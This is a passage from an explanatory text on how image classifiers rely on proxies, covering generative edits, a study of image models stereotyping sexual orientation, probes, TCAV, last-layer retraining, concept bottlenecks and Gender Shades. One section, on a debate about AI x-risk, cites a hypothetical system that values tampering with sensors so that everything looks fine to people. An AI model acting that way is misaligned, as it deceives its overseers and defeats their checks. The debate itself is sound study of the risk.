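The main weakness of this method is that the generator was trained on photographs in which attributes occur together, so an edit meant to change one attribute may also change others. For small edits, the change in the classifier's score is roughly the sum, over all attributes, of the classifier's sensitivity to each one times the amount the edit changed it. Suppose a classifier ignores lipstick but has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the curve of the mouth. If an edit that adds lipstick also raises the curve by 0.3, the score rises by 0.15, and an experimenter who notices only the lipstick will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses it.

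Some of Denton and colleagues' edits changed more than the intended feature. Moving a face in the "high cheekbones" direction visibly changed the mouth, so they discarded that result as meaningless for judging bias. Adding make-up sometimes removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. They had tried to prevent these side effects by balancing smiles and the dataset's "male" label when they fitted each direction. They also inspected the edited faces and judged that expressions stayed the same for many edits, including age, hair colour, stubble and make-up, but left a larger check with independent raters to future work. Lipstick had the biggest effect, and a small change in mouth shape would be hardest to rule out for that edit.

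Both the generator and the classifier were trained on CelebA. If people with lipstick smile more often in that collection, the classifier may use lipstick as a proxy for a smile, and the generator may add a slight smile along with the lipstick. Either would raise the classifier's smile score. Denton and colleagues recommend training the generator on a larger and more varied set of faces, which would make an added smile a less likely explanation.

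Another approach specifies which attributes should change together. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) combines a generator with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. It used this method to test a classifier of "attractive" faces trained on CelebA, and found bias with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace. The graph is still an assumption that people make. For example, ageing turns hair grey, so an edit for age should arguably change the hair too, but a test of whether the classifier responds to wrinkles needs an edit that leaves the hair unchanged.

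### A search for the attributes that matter

Denton and colleagues could test only the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for attributes without a list. Its generator learns to redraw photographs and is penalized when the classifier's output for the new version differs from its output for the original, which pushes it to reproduce the details the classifier uses. A search then moves each of the generator's internal style settings up and down and records the average change in the classifier's score. It keeps the setting with the largest effect, removes the pictures for which that setting is enough to explain the classifier's output, and repeats with the rest.

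The table shows how many of 1,000 pictures the classifier labeled differently after at most ten settings were changed. The middle column is for a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |
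| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The ordinary generator was almost as good for faces, but it failed completely for retinal images because it drew only healthy eyes. So if an edit doesn't change the classifier's score, the generator may simply be unable to draw the cue the classifier uses.

The classifier for cats and dogs required more changes. Adjusting ten settings changed a quarter of its answers and adjusting forty changed 94%, which suggests that it combines many cues and doesn't depend on one or two.

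When the researchers asked people to describe the attribute that most influenced the perceived-age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". In the earlier example of a composite face, glasses could appear even if adding them to a young face didn't change the score. StylEx adds the glasses and records how the score changes, so it gives much better evidence that the classifier relies on them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training penalty favors any edit that controls the classifier's score. An edit could add visible glasses along with a faint pattern that also affects the score. Photographs of the same people with and without real glasses would test this.

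*Explaining in Style* also warns that the edited pictures show what affects the classifier's output, not what is true of the world. If adding glasses to a face changes the age the classifier predicts, the cause may be a bias in the training pictures.

### Requests to make a face look gay or straight

Vision-language models that can edit pictures make the experiment much simpler, because the experimenter only has to write a request. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, started with 1,002 artificial faces from three public collections. They asked two commercial models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, to make each person look gay or straight and Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, with one request for each of the eight combinations. In a pilot, the models sometimes added a romantic partner, a rainbow pin or a flag, so the final request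 ruled out extra people and symbols.

The Google model carried out nearly every request. The OpenAI model refused about 24% of them even after five attempts, and refused more often when the request included the word "gay". Datta and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to distinguish the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right for 83% to 84% of the Google model's pictures and 87% to 88% of the OpenAI model's. As a control, they split pictures from the same request into two groups and trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. Those classifiers were right 50% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

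Refusals could have distorted the OpenAI result, since they may have slightly changed the mix of faces used for the "gay" pictures. Refusals can't explain the Google result, because that model refused only five of 8,016 requests. Qwen, whose weights are free to download, refused none, and classifiers separated its pictures with 84% to 90% accuracy. Backgrounds can't explain the results either, because accuracy was still 85% after the researchers cropped the pictures to the face.

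Some of the difference was in facial expression. In a sample of the OpenAI model's pictures, the "gay" faces had wider and more open mouths. When Datta and colleagues kept only the middle 60% of pictures by mouth opening, accuracy fell to 72%. The remaining pictures could still differ in mouth width, so expression may explain more than this drop suggests. In a map of which regions affected a classifier's answer, skin and hair had the most weight. Hair accounted for about 49% in faces that looked female and 22% to 27% in those that looked male. Skin and hair cover most of a head, which may inflate their shares.

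### Why 88% is not a fact about gay people

The faces were generated, so none had a sexual orientation. Each face's label is the word "gay" or "straight" in the prompt that produced it, and the classifiers' accuracy measures how consistently an image generator draws different faces for the two words. That consistency is evidence of a stereotype stored in the generator, whether or not any part of the stereotype is true.

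Suppose an image generator puts an earring on 88% of the people it draws as gay and 12% of those it draws as straight. A classifier that checks only for earrings will be right about 88% of these images. If 6% of gay people and 5% of straight people wear one in real photographs, the same rule will be right 50.5% of the time in a balanced group. The accuracy on the generated images would be 88% even if the real difference were zero or reversed, so it can't be compared with Wang and Kosinski's AUC of 0.81, which was for photographs of real people.

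The request also presupposes that gay people look different. To follow it, a model has to change something visible, and it can only draw on associations from its training, which may come from photographs, captions, films or advertisements. The experiment shows that the models had such associations and applied them across hundreds of faces, but it doesn't measure how strongly the associations affect pictures when the prompt doesn't mention sexual orientation.

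In a separate test on 150 of the faces, both models consistently refused to say whether a person in a picture was gay or straight. When Datta and colleagues showed them two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, the models refused more than 90% of the time. The stereotype still appeared when the researchers asked for short character sketches of the people in the edited pictures, without mentioning the earlier request. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common in sketches based on the "gay" pictures, and contact sports were more common in those based on the "straight" ones.

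Datta and colleagues ran the same experiment with criminal records. The classifiers initially separated the OpenAI model's "criminal" and "innocent" pictures with 97% accuracy, but that model had been adding booking placards and mugshot backgrounds. After the researchers banned these, accuracy was 86% for the OpenAI model and 77% for the Google model. For Qwen, accuracy was only 54% even without the ban. If these pictures reflected a fact about criminals' faces, it would be odd for one capable model to draw almost no consistent difference.

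### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses generated faces to challenge one argument for expecting a catastrophe from superhuman AI. The argument is that human values are fragile. An AI system that learned all of them except the dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet face generators almost never leave out the nose. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, Grace argues, the remaining errors may be small enough to be harmless.

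Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let *U* be the true value of an outcome and *U*′ the learned value, and suppose they never differ by more than *ε*. If *a* is the truly best outcome and *b* is the one that *U*′ ranks highest, then

*U*(*b*) ≥ *U*′(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*a*) − 2*ε*,

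so choosing *b* loses at most 2*ε*. But Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, in which the learned values are nearly right for ordinary situations and badly wrong for a few. Their example is a system that gives a high value to tampering with sensors so that everything looks fine to people.

They also object that a face generator only imitates existing examples. To do better than any human example, a system would have to search for high-scoring outcomes, and the image that a face detector scores highest is not a face.

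In Zhou and colleagues' formula, a face generator samples from *p*(*x*), with *β* = 0, whereas maximising a face score corresponds to making *β* extremely large. Suppose a random sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being an image that isn't a face but outscores every real face. If a system draws 1,000 samples and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it keeps such an image is about 0.1%. With ten million samples, the chance is over 99.99%, even though the scoring method is the same.

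Realistic samples are therefore good evidence that a generator has learned what faces usually contain, including noses, but weak evidence that a face score stays accurate when a search looks for the images that score highest. A grotesque image found by maximising the score shows that the score is wrong for some images, though such images may almost never turn up in ordinary use. A defender of Grace's analogy can answer that image generators work well without maximising any face score, and that future AI systems might not maximise a learned value either. The disagreement then depends largely on how hard those systems will search, which can't be determined from pictures of faces.

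Checking that generated images look realistic also does little to identify proxies. Denton and colleagues' generator produced convincing faces, but adding make-up could remove a beard. Each face could look realistic on its own because the error was in which features the generator changed together.

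## Probing the inside of the network

Besides testing a classifier with edited pictures, researchers can record the activity of its internal units and look for the concept there. A network that represents cows separately from grass at least has the information it needs to recognise a cow on a beach. But a network can encode a cue without relying on it, so researchers also have to change the internal activity and measure how the output changes.

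### Finding a concept in the activity

To build a linear probe for grass, a researcher runs pictures with and without grass through a trained network and records the activity of one layer as a list *a* of, say, 512 numbers per picture. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a logistic regression that predicts "grass" from a weighted sum, *w*·*a* + *b*, and tests it on new pictures.

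If the probe does much better than chance, a weighted sum of the layer's activity carries information about grass, but later layers may not use that information. Suppose one unit, *a*₁, responds to the animal, another, *a*₂, responds to grass, and the cow score is 4*a*₁. A probe can detect grass perfectly from *a*₂, but changing *a*₂ doesn't affect the score.

A probe can even succeed when the layer has no separate information about grass. Suppose the layer represents only whether a cow is present, and 95% of the cow pictures but 5% of the others show grass. A probe that answers "grass" whenever the layer indicates a cow will be right 95% of the time. *ICON decomposition* (2026) criticises probes for this reason and instead divides the variation in a layer's activity among all the concepts and the label at once. Another remedy is to test the probe on pictures where half of the cows and half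 of the other subjects appear on grass, which would reduce this probe's accuracy to 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for concepts in single units. Their method uses pictures in which people have marked and named objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. It compares the areas where a unit is highly active with the areas marked for each concept, and scores the match as the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers. If a unit is active over 100 squares, horses cover 300, and 60 squares belong to both, the score is 60/(100 + 300 − 60), or about 0.18. The method names the unit after its best-scoring concept if the score passes a threshold of only 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual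 Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version, reports that single units matched human concepts significantly better than arbitrary combinations of units did.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activities as a sum of learned directions,

*a* ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + …,

in which most of the amounts *cᵢ* are zero for any one picture. A common training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus *λ*Σ|*cᵢ*|, so the autoencoder gives up some accuracy to use fewer directions. A researcher then looks at the pictures with the largest *c*₁ and names *d*₁ after whatever they have in common.

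These directions also need a causal test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements in a language model into features. The features most aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour only 17.6% of the time, but that was nearly three times as often as removing the best-aligned ones.

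### Sensitivity to a concept direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) connected a probe to a network's output. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a category's score rises when the network's internal activity moves slightly towards a concept.

To test a zebra classifier for stripes, a researcher fits a linear probe that separates the activity for striped pictures from the activity for random ones. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each zebra picture *x*, the sensitivity is

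*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*))·*v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activity, *h* is the zebra score as a function of that activity, and ∇*h* is the slope of the score with respect to each unit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

With two units, *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a slope of (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so the picture counts toward the score. If 80 out of 100 zebra pictures count, the TCAV score is 0.8. Any set of pictures yields a direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues refit the probe, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

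TCAV tells us more than a probe because it uses the slope of the network's own score. But the TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 on every picture gives a score of 1. The direction can also mix concepts. Suppose most of the pictures that define "grass" contain cows, and *v* is 0.6 on the animal unit and 0.8 on the grass unit. If the cow score has a slope of 5 on the animal unit and 0 on the grass unit, the sensitivity is 3 for every picture. "Grass" then gets a TCAV score of 1, even though the grass unit has no effect on the cow score.

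Kim and colleagues applied the method to the "dumbbell" category of a widely used image network. Using just 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they found that arms mattered more to the "dumbbell" score than the other concepts they tried. This is consistent with Mordvintsev and colleagues' generated images of dumbbells, which included arms. However, the pictures of arms may also have shown muscles, gym equipment or bare skin, and any of these could have contributed to the direction computed for arms.

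They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. The word always matched the category in one training set and was less reliable in the others. To see which cue each network used, they measured its accuracy on pictures without words. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, the networks used the picture more when the words were less reliable, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. This is good evidence for TCAV when the concepts are easy to separate, as words and objects are, but grass and cows in ordinary photographs are harder to separate.

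### Concepts present but unused

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network relies on it. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) searched for visual patterns that might carry a shortcut in a network that had learned it, then looked for the same patterns in a network whose training data lacked the shortcut correlation. The patterns were still separable in the second network, and they predicted the label again when the researchers restored the correlation in the data. An auditor therefore can't tell from separable patterns which of the two networks learned the shortcut. In further tests, weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them, and an auditor can use this kind of evidence to tell the networks apart.

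A network can also use information that a linear probe barely detects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of activities, called a token. It produces its answer from an additional summary token. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' tokens changed the answer, even though linear probes could read the count from them only weakly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a cue. In the last layers, probes could easily read the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing them had little effect, probably because the summary token already contained the information needed for the answer.

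### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies images by their background may still encode the object well enough to recognise it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They then tested each network on birds with both kinds of background and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

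| Training birds on the matching background | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last row is surprising, because the background predicted the labels in that training set as well as the bird did. The network may use both cues but give the background more weight. Suppose it computes the score *b* + 2*g*, where *b* is +1 for a waterbird's features and −1 for a landbird's, *g* is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified. Against grey, *g* is about 0, so the same bird scores about 1 and is classified correctly.

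If the last layer's weights are the problem, changing them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted to a smaller set of pictures, in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. For a network trained on the standard 95% version, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The average, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on typical pictures. For classifying blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

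These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may not have learned the bird features from the Waterbirds labels. But the researchers also tested networks without pretraining, using pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex image. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label only 99% of the time, a new last layer could identify the vehicles too. Networks that seem not to use a harder cue therefore often encode it, but not always.

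Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with disrupted textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76% to 65%.

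Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations after last-layer retraining. Their later paper, *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), shows how worst-group accuracy can hide this. In its skin-cancer training set, a coloured patch appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 correctly identified 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, and 37% when the researchers inserted one. After they retrained the last layer on balanced groups, the figures rose to 75% and 51%. Worst-group accuracy improved by 14 points, but inserting a patch now lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 24 points instead of 20. Much of the gain seems to have come from calling more lesions malignant, because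 accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%.

Le and colleagues also tried to switch off the units responsible for the shortcut. For each unit, they made a heat map of the image area that drove its activity and measured what share of that area lay on the patch. Disconnecting the units with an average share above 0.7 only raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%. Some units responded to the patch alone, but others responded sometimes to the patch and sometimes to the lesion, so disconnecting them would also have removed useful information. The researchers found it harder to identify a clear set of units for the shortcut in vision transformers.

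### Withdrawing a cue layer by layer

A more direct causal test changes only the activity that a cue produces. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, start with a picture and a matched version without the cue, such as the same bird on a different background. They run both through the network and save the activity at every layer. They then rerun the original picture, but at one layer they replace the activity at the cue's location with the saved activity from the matched picture. The remaining layers process this mixture and produce a new score. The researchers repeat the test at each layer.

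Let *z* be the original score for the predicted category, *z*₀ the score for the matched picture, and *zₗ* the score after the replacement at layer *l*. The withdrawability score is

*Wₗ* = (*z* − *zₗ*)/(*z* − *z*₀).

Suppose a waterbird on water scores 6.0 and the same bird without the water scores 2.0, so the water adds 4.0. If replacing the activity at an early layer lowers the score from 6.0 to 2.4, the replacement removes 90% of the water's effect, and *W* = 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 5.6, *W* = 0.4/4.0 = 0.1, because the water's influence has by then mostly spread to parts of the network outside its original location.

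Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference in activity between the two pictures remained at the cue's location. In 80% to 89% of cases, this share fell before withdrawability did, so at some stage information about the cue had spread but a local replacement still worked. In a later stage, which they call lock-in, withdrawability falls and stays low for several layers. The table shows how often lock-in occurred and the median depth at which it began, where 0 is the input and 1 is the output. The last column compares the best correction before lock-in with the best one after it.

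| Pictures and network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth | Gain in worst-group accuracy from correcting earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misread. It refers to the lasting influence of a cue that the network has already processed. Removing the water from the picture itself removes its whole effect by definition, because that is how the researchers measure the effect. Some persistence is inevitable, because each layer combines information from neighbouring or distant locations, and the last layers pool it all. The more useful finding is how early the influence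 starts to persist, roughly 60% of the way through the network.

The percentages don't show how often classifiers rely on backgrounds, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score. The method also needs a good matched picture without the cue. Such pictures are easy to make for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose creators pasted the objects onto the backgrounds, but removing a cue like camera angle from a picture of a face is much harder.

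Wang and Lu used their measurements to build a correction. A small added network chooses a layer for each picture and replaces the activity at the cue's location with an estimate based on the surrounding activity. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, compared with 89.8% and 66.2% for retraining the last layer. The comparison isn't quite even because the correction needs an outline of the cue in every test picture. But when both versions had the outlines, choosing a layer for each picture beat using the best fixed layer by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

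### Penalising reliance on the background

Retraining the last layer requires labelled pictures in which the bird and background don't match. Fel and colleagues tested whether a direction in the network's activity could supply the information those pictures provide. They made a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, all on matching backgrounds, so the labels gave no indication of which cue to use.

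To find the background direction, they took 64 birds, showed each on both land and water, and averaged the difference in the network's activity between the two versions. This used 128 pictures and no bird labels. Scaled to length 1, the average difference is a direction *v*. They then added a penalty to the training loss, which in its simplest form is

loss = classification loss + *λ* × average of (∇*s*(*z*)·*v*)²,

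where *z* is the activity at the chosen layer, *s* is the output score, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity in brackets is the same kind of slope that TCAV uses. If moving one unit along the background direction raises the score by 2, the penalty is 4*λ*. If it raises the score by 0.1, the penalty is 0.01*λ*. When two rules have the same classification loss, even a small penalty favours the one that ignores the background.

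The network was DINOv2, which had learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Ordinary training on the confounded birds gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying the penalty to the last layer of activity gave 93% to 97.7%, depending on how the researchers measured reliance, and applying it at a middle layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%. Fel and colleagues also generated pictures that maximised the two bird scores. Pictures from the ordinarily trained network mostly showed branches and water, while those from the penalised networks showed birds.

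This is strong evidence that the labels were the obstacle, because the same training birds produced a very different classifier once the researchers had ruled out the background. The method still needed outside information, since somebody had to know that the background was the proxy and make pictures that varied only the background. DINOv2 had probably already learned good bird features, so the penalty may work less well on a network that hasn't yet learned the concept.

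How researchers choose the direction also matters. Fel and colleagues found that the average difference worked better than the probes they tried. Suppose unit 1 responds to grass plus lighting, and unit 2 to lighting alone. The best probe for grass subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the lighting, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71). But adding grass to a picture changes only unit 1, so the average difference points along (1, 0). For a score that depends only on unit 2, the slope is correctly 0 along the average difference but −0.71 along the probe's direction, which a penalty would wrongly treat as reliance on grass.

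A background is a relatively easy proxy to penalise because it occupies its own part of the picture. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared several training methods that use explanations to steer a network away from shortcuts. The methods reduced reliance on a shortcut most easily when it could be isolated from the object. A cow's coat colour would be harder to isolate because it belongs to the same pixels as the cow's shape.

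### What heat maps leave out

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the output, often calculated from the slope of the score. If the map for "cow" highlights the grass, that is a reason to suspect a shortcut. If it highlights the animal, it doesn't show whether the network used the outline, the black and white patches, or the colour of the coat. Wang and Kosinski's patch test had the same limitation with faces.

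People can also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers two kinds of heat map from two of their networks trained on captioned pictures, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The two kinds of heat map never both conveyed the right answer for the same condition.

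Another problem is that averaging maps over a whole collection can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They compared maps from the classifier under audit with maps from two other networks, one trained to predict the suspected proxy and one trained on balanced data, then grouped pictures with similar patterns. They found several distinct patterns within a single collection, with different error rates. Masking the regions that their maps linked to the intended task reduced accuracy substantially, so those regions mattered, but it didn't show which property of a region mattered.

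### Concept bottlenecks and their leaks

Some researchers build the explanation into the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model for identifying birds, one model predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" and "yellow belly", and a second, usually small model identifies the bird from those predictions alone. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct mistakes. But the first model learns from labels attached to whole pictures, so it can learn a proxy for a concept instead of the concept itself.

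In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a bird picture. A model trained on a standard dataset of 200 bird species still confidently predicted three concepts that describe the bill. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of them. Another model learned features of German traffic signs, including the digits 1 and 2, which often occur together. Erasing the 1 barely changed its output for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. These are single examples, but they show that a model can detect something other than what a concept's name describes.

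To measure the effect, the researchers generated scenes with two to four simple shapes. They trained a model on scenes where a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces) always appeared together. When it was tested on scenes where the shapes appeared independently, its accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. It had learned the ring and used it as a proxy for the ball. The icosphere was also poorly learned with a weaker correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, but the problem did not show up in accuracy on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation. Learning of uncorrelated shapes could also suffer. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders were not correlated with either. The researchers suggest that the model failed to learn visual features that cubes and cylinders share.

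Giving extra weight to pictures that contained only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% when the correlation was 0.94. This can't work when the correlation is perfect, because there are no such pictures.

A bottleneck can also leak information through the strength of its predictions. Suppose "webbed feet" gets a score of 0.95 for a duck on water and 0.75 for the same duck on land. A person would read both as "yes", but the second stage can recover the background from the difference. Removing a concept such as "water" from the list may therefore leave its influence in place. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, make this point and add that a model that relied heavily on the removed concept may perform badly without it. They retrain the model on reweighted and altered pictures in which the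 unwanted concept no longer predicts the label, which raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26%. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* shows that the problem can persist even when people write the second stage by hand, because a model can learn poor concepts that still lead to the right answers.

### How a unit gets its name

The names given to a network's internal units and directions depend on the labelled pictures used to find them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. Network dissection gave very different names to 60 of 123 units, including one that was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. Another method, which explains each category as a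 weighted list of concepts, explained hockey arenas by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and by "plaything" and "road" with the other.

TCAV's directions also varied between the two collections. For 32 concepts, the average cosine between them was about 0.08, so they were nearly at right angles on average. The probes used to find them worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. In a layer with hundreds of units, many different directions can separate the same pictures, so a low cosine doesn't show that either probe failed. But TCAV measures the slope along one direction, so using two directions at right angles can produce opposite results about whether the network relies on a concept.

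Ramaswamy and colleagues also doubt explanations that describe an easily learned category in terms of concepts that are harder to learn. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than it recognises any of these objects, it must be using something else as well, perhaps the tiles or the layout. A fixed list of concepts can't reveal a cue that isn't on it, a problem that *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) also raises. Longer lists are harder for people to use. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when the list had 8, but 57% when it had 32.

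Calling a unit a "horse detector" raises the same question as a classifier's "horse" label. The unit might respond to horses, or to saddles, fences or brown texture, and a high overlap score on one collection of images can't show which. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the unit like a classifier, by changing the setting, removing the horse and showing unusual horses. Even if the unit passed, the classifier might not use it. To test that, the experimenter could set the unit's activity to the level it has without a horse and check whether the classifier's "horse" score falls.

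## Unequal errors and the fairness of face analysis

A classifier that relies on a proxy makes more mistakes on members of a category that lack it. For example, one that recognizes cows by the grass around them makes more errors on cows on beaches. When a classifier is used on people, those who lack the proxy may mostly belong to one group. That group then gets more of the errors, even if the classifier uses no other information about group membership.

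Suppose a classifier for "woman" relies partly on long hair. It misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 70% of women have short hair, and in group B, 30% do. The error rates are then

group A: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 2% = 14.6%

group B: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%.

An auditor who compares the two groups will find about twice as many errors for women in group A, but no difference when comparing only women with the same hair length. Women in group A still bear more of the errors, and hair length helps to explain why. Adding more pictures of them to the training set would probably help, but mainly because it would add more women with short hair.

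### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of this kind. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers. The table gives the percentage of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

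| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracies, 88% to 94%, did not show this disparity. It also appeared in the South African portraits alone, where error rates were 24% to 36% for darker-skinned women and below 6% for every other group. Those portraits were consistent and of good quality, so the lower resolution and more varied poses common in the African portraits as a whole probably do not fully explain the disparity.

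Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might go with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. The low error rates for darker-skinned men don't rule out skin colour as the cause, because a classifier that tended to label dark faces "man" would make its errors on those faces mostly with women. A better test is to change only the skin tone of a face.

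### Changing the skin and cropping the hair

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They worked at IBM and used the August 2018 version of its classifier on a close copy of the parliamentary collection. Its error rate was 17.5% for darker-skinned women, about half the earlier figure, and 1.5% for lighter-skinned women.

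They lightened or darkened each face using both a simple shift in brightness and a slower method that looked more realistic. Of 212 darker-skinned women, five became correctly classified after the simple lightening and nine after the realistic one. Of 296 lighter-skinned women, none became misclassified after the simple darkening and two did after the realistic one.

The researchers call the effect of skin type minimal, which slightly understates it. The classifier had misclassified only about 37 of the darker-skinned women, so the nine corrections removed about a quarter of the errors. But the error rate would still be about 13% without those nine, so skin tone explains only a small part of the gap.

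Next they considered hair. They classed 72% of the darker-skinned women and 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired. IBM's classifier was right for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. If the darker-skinned women had had short hair as rarely as the lighter-skinned women, these figures imply that their error rate would have fallen from 20.2% to 15.8%, compared with 4.9% for lighter-skinned women. By this rough calculation, the different shares of short hair explain less than a third of the gap. (The implied totals don't quite match the 17.5% and 1.5% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

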